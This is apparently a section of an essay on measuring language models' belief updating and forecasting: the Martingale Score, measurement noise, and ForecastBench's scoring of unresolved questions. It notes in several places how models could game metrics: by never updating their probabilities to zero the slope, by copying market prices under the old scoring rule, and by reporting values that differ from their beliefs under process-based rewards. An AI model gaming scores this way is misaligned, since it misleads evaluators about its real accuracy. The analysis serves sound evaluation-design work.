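*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the first test to language models. It treated a model's initial answer as its prior belief and its answer after further reasoning as its updated belief. A separate judge model, GPT-4o, read the text and assigned a probability to each belief. The Martingale Score is the slope of a regression of the change in belief on the prior belief. A positive slope means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, a pattern the paper calls belief entrenchment.

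The study covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and three kinds of question: forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. The slope averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A slope of 0.037 means that a prior 10 percentage points higher goes with an update only about 0.4 points higher, but this effect applies to each step of reasoning and can accumulate.

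Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. The results were different when two copies of a model debated forecasting questions. Of the 18 slopes, 12 were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

On the forecasting questions, slopes further from zero went with worse Brier scores. In step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to one slightly worse. So the test seems to detect a fault that matters for accuracy. The paper says it did not demonstrate the same link for the decisions on papers, possibly because acceptance is a noisy judgment.

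He, Shirado and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective, as a further test of its usefulness. A model could then meet the objective by never changing its stated probability, because its updates would all be zero and so the slope would be zero, however poor its first answers were. They propose to count such training as a success if the Brier score also improves, which can't be checked without outcomes.

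Noise in measuring beliefs is another problem. If the judge reads a prior belief as too high, the following update looks too low, so random errors produce a negative slope even for a perfectly rational model. For example, if true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors one of 0.05, the slope is

−0.05² / (0.2² + 0.05²) ≈ −0.06

which is larger in size than the average He, Shirado and colleagues found for forecasts. Their positive slopes probably understate the entrenchment, since this error pushes the other way. The same errors would add 0.005 to the movement test's average. If the errors come from the forecaster instead of the judge, both tests penalize an honest forecaster's random variation, as consistency checks do, and neither penalizes a fixed 0.5.

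Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected both tests for this noise in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They had five models choose experiments in areas such as protein design and catalysis, then estimated the models' beliefs about which options were best. All five overreacted to new data, the opposite of entrenchment. This happened mostly in the first round, when they went from relying on prior knowledge alone to relying on results. So whether a model entrenches or overreacts seems to depend on the task, and neither finding shows whether its stated probabilities are closer to 0.5 than its beliefs.

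Comparing a model's updates with someone else's can reveal more. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) paired Metaculus questions with news articles, making 1,613 pairs, and compared each model's change of forecast after reading the news with the change in the human crowd's forecast. The models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, often moved in the right direction but much less than the crowd did. A forecaster who halves every belief's distance from 0.5 would show the same pattern, moving from 0.65 to 0.7 when the crowd moves from 0.8 to 0.9. So would a model that failed to see why the news mattered, and the comparison can't distinguish the two. The paper does report that models asked to state a probability often fell back on conservative or generic values.

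They scored forecasts against the crowd instead of the outcome because, in their view, scoring against the outcome penalizes reasonable uncertainty about events that then happen. That is true on any single question, but over many questions a proper score favors exactly the uncertainty that the evidence justifies. The crowd's real advantage is therefore that it is less noisy and available sooner.

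### What forecasting systems do with unresolved questions

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, at first scored unresolved questions from forecasting platforms against the platforms' latest community forecasts. This provided an early score for questions such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

The benchmark no longer appears to do this. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculates its scores from the published code and data. A group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, answered 90 platform questions in July 2024, and 57 of them had resolved by August 2026. Scoring the group on those 57 alone gives 75.58 on the benchmark's 100-point index. The published score is 75.6, so the other 33 questions seem to have no effect.

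Market prices still play a part in the score, but a safer one. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that the benchmark now adjusts for each question's difficulty, which it measures by the market's own Brier score. If m is the market price and y the outcome, the adjusted loss is

(r − y)² − (m − y)²

The forecaster's report r appears only in the first term, so the adjustment does not change the incentive to report honestly. Under the old rule, the loss on an unresolved question was (r − m)², and the best report was the price the forecaster expected.

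The old rule would have favored models that copy market prices. In its tournament version, the benchmark shows forecasters a market price from about ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. On 3,175 resolved questions that Dominus examined, the older prices had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the prices on the due date had a score of 0.0767. If the newer prices are unbiased given the older ones, the average squared difference between the two sets of prices equals the difference between their scores, 0.0076. A model that copied the older price would then have received an average penalty of only 0.0076 when scored against the newer price, compared with 0.0843 against the outcomes.

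Forecasters who know better than the market would have scored worse under the old rule. On their 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters had a better Brier score than the market (0.0830 versus 0.1003). The old rule would still have counted each of their departures from the price as an error, unless the price later moved toward them.

Echo, an AI forecaster, also trains on unresolved events, but its rewards do not depend on later forecasts. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites Echo's technical blog for its use of "process-based rewards", which grade how the model reasons. According to besthub.dev's *Echo* page, the system scores the reasoning from 1 to 5 on criteria such as how well it combines several causes or evaluates possible triggers. Such rewards may teach a model to look for the right evidence. But if the criteria cover only the reasoning, a model that weighs all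 the right factors and believes 0.8 gets the same marks whether it reports 0.8 or 0.5.
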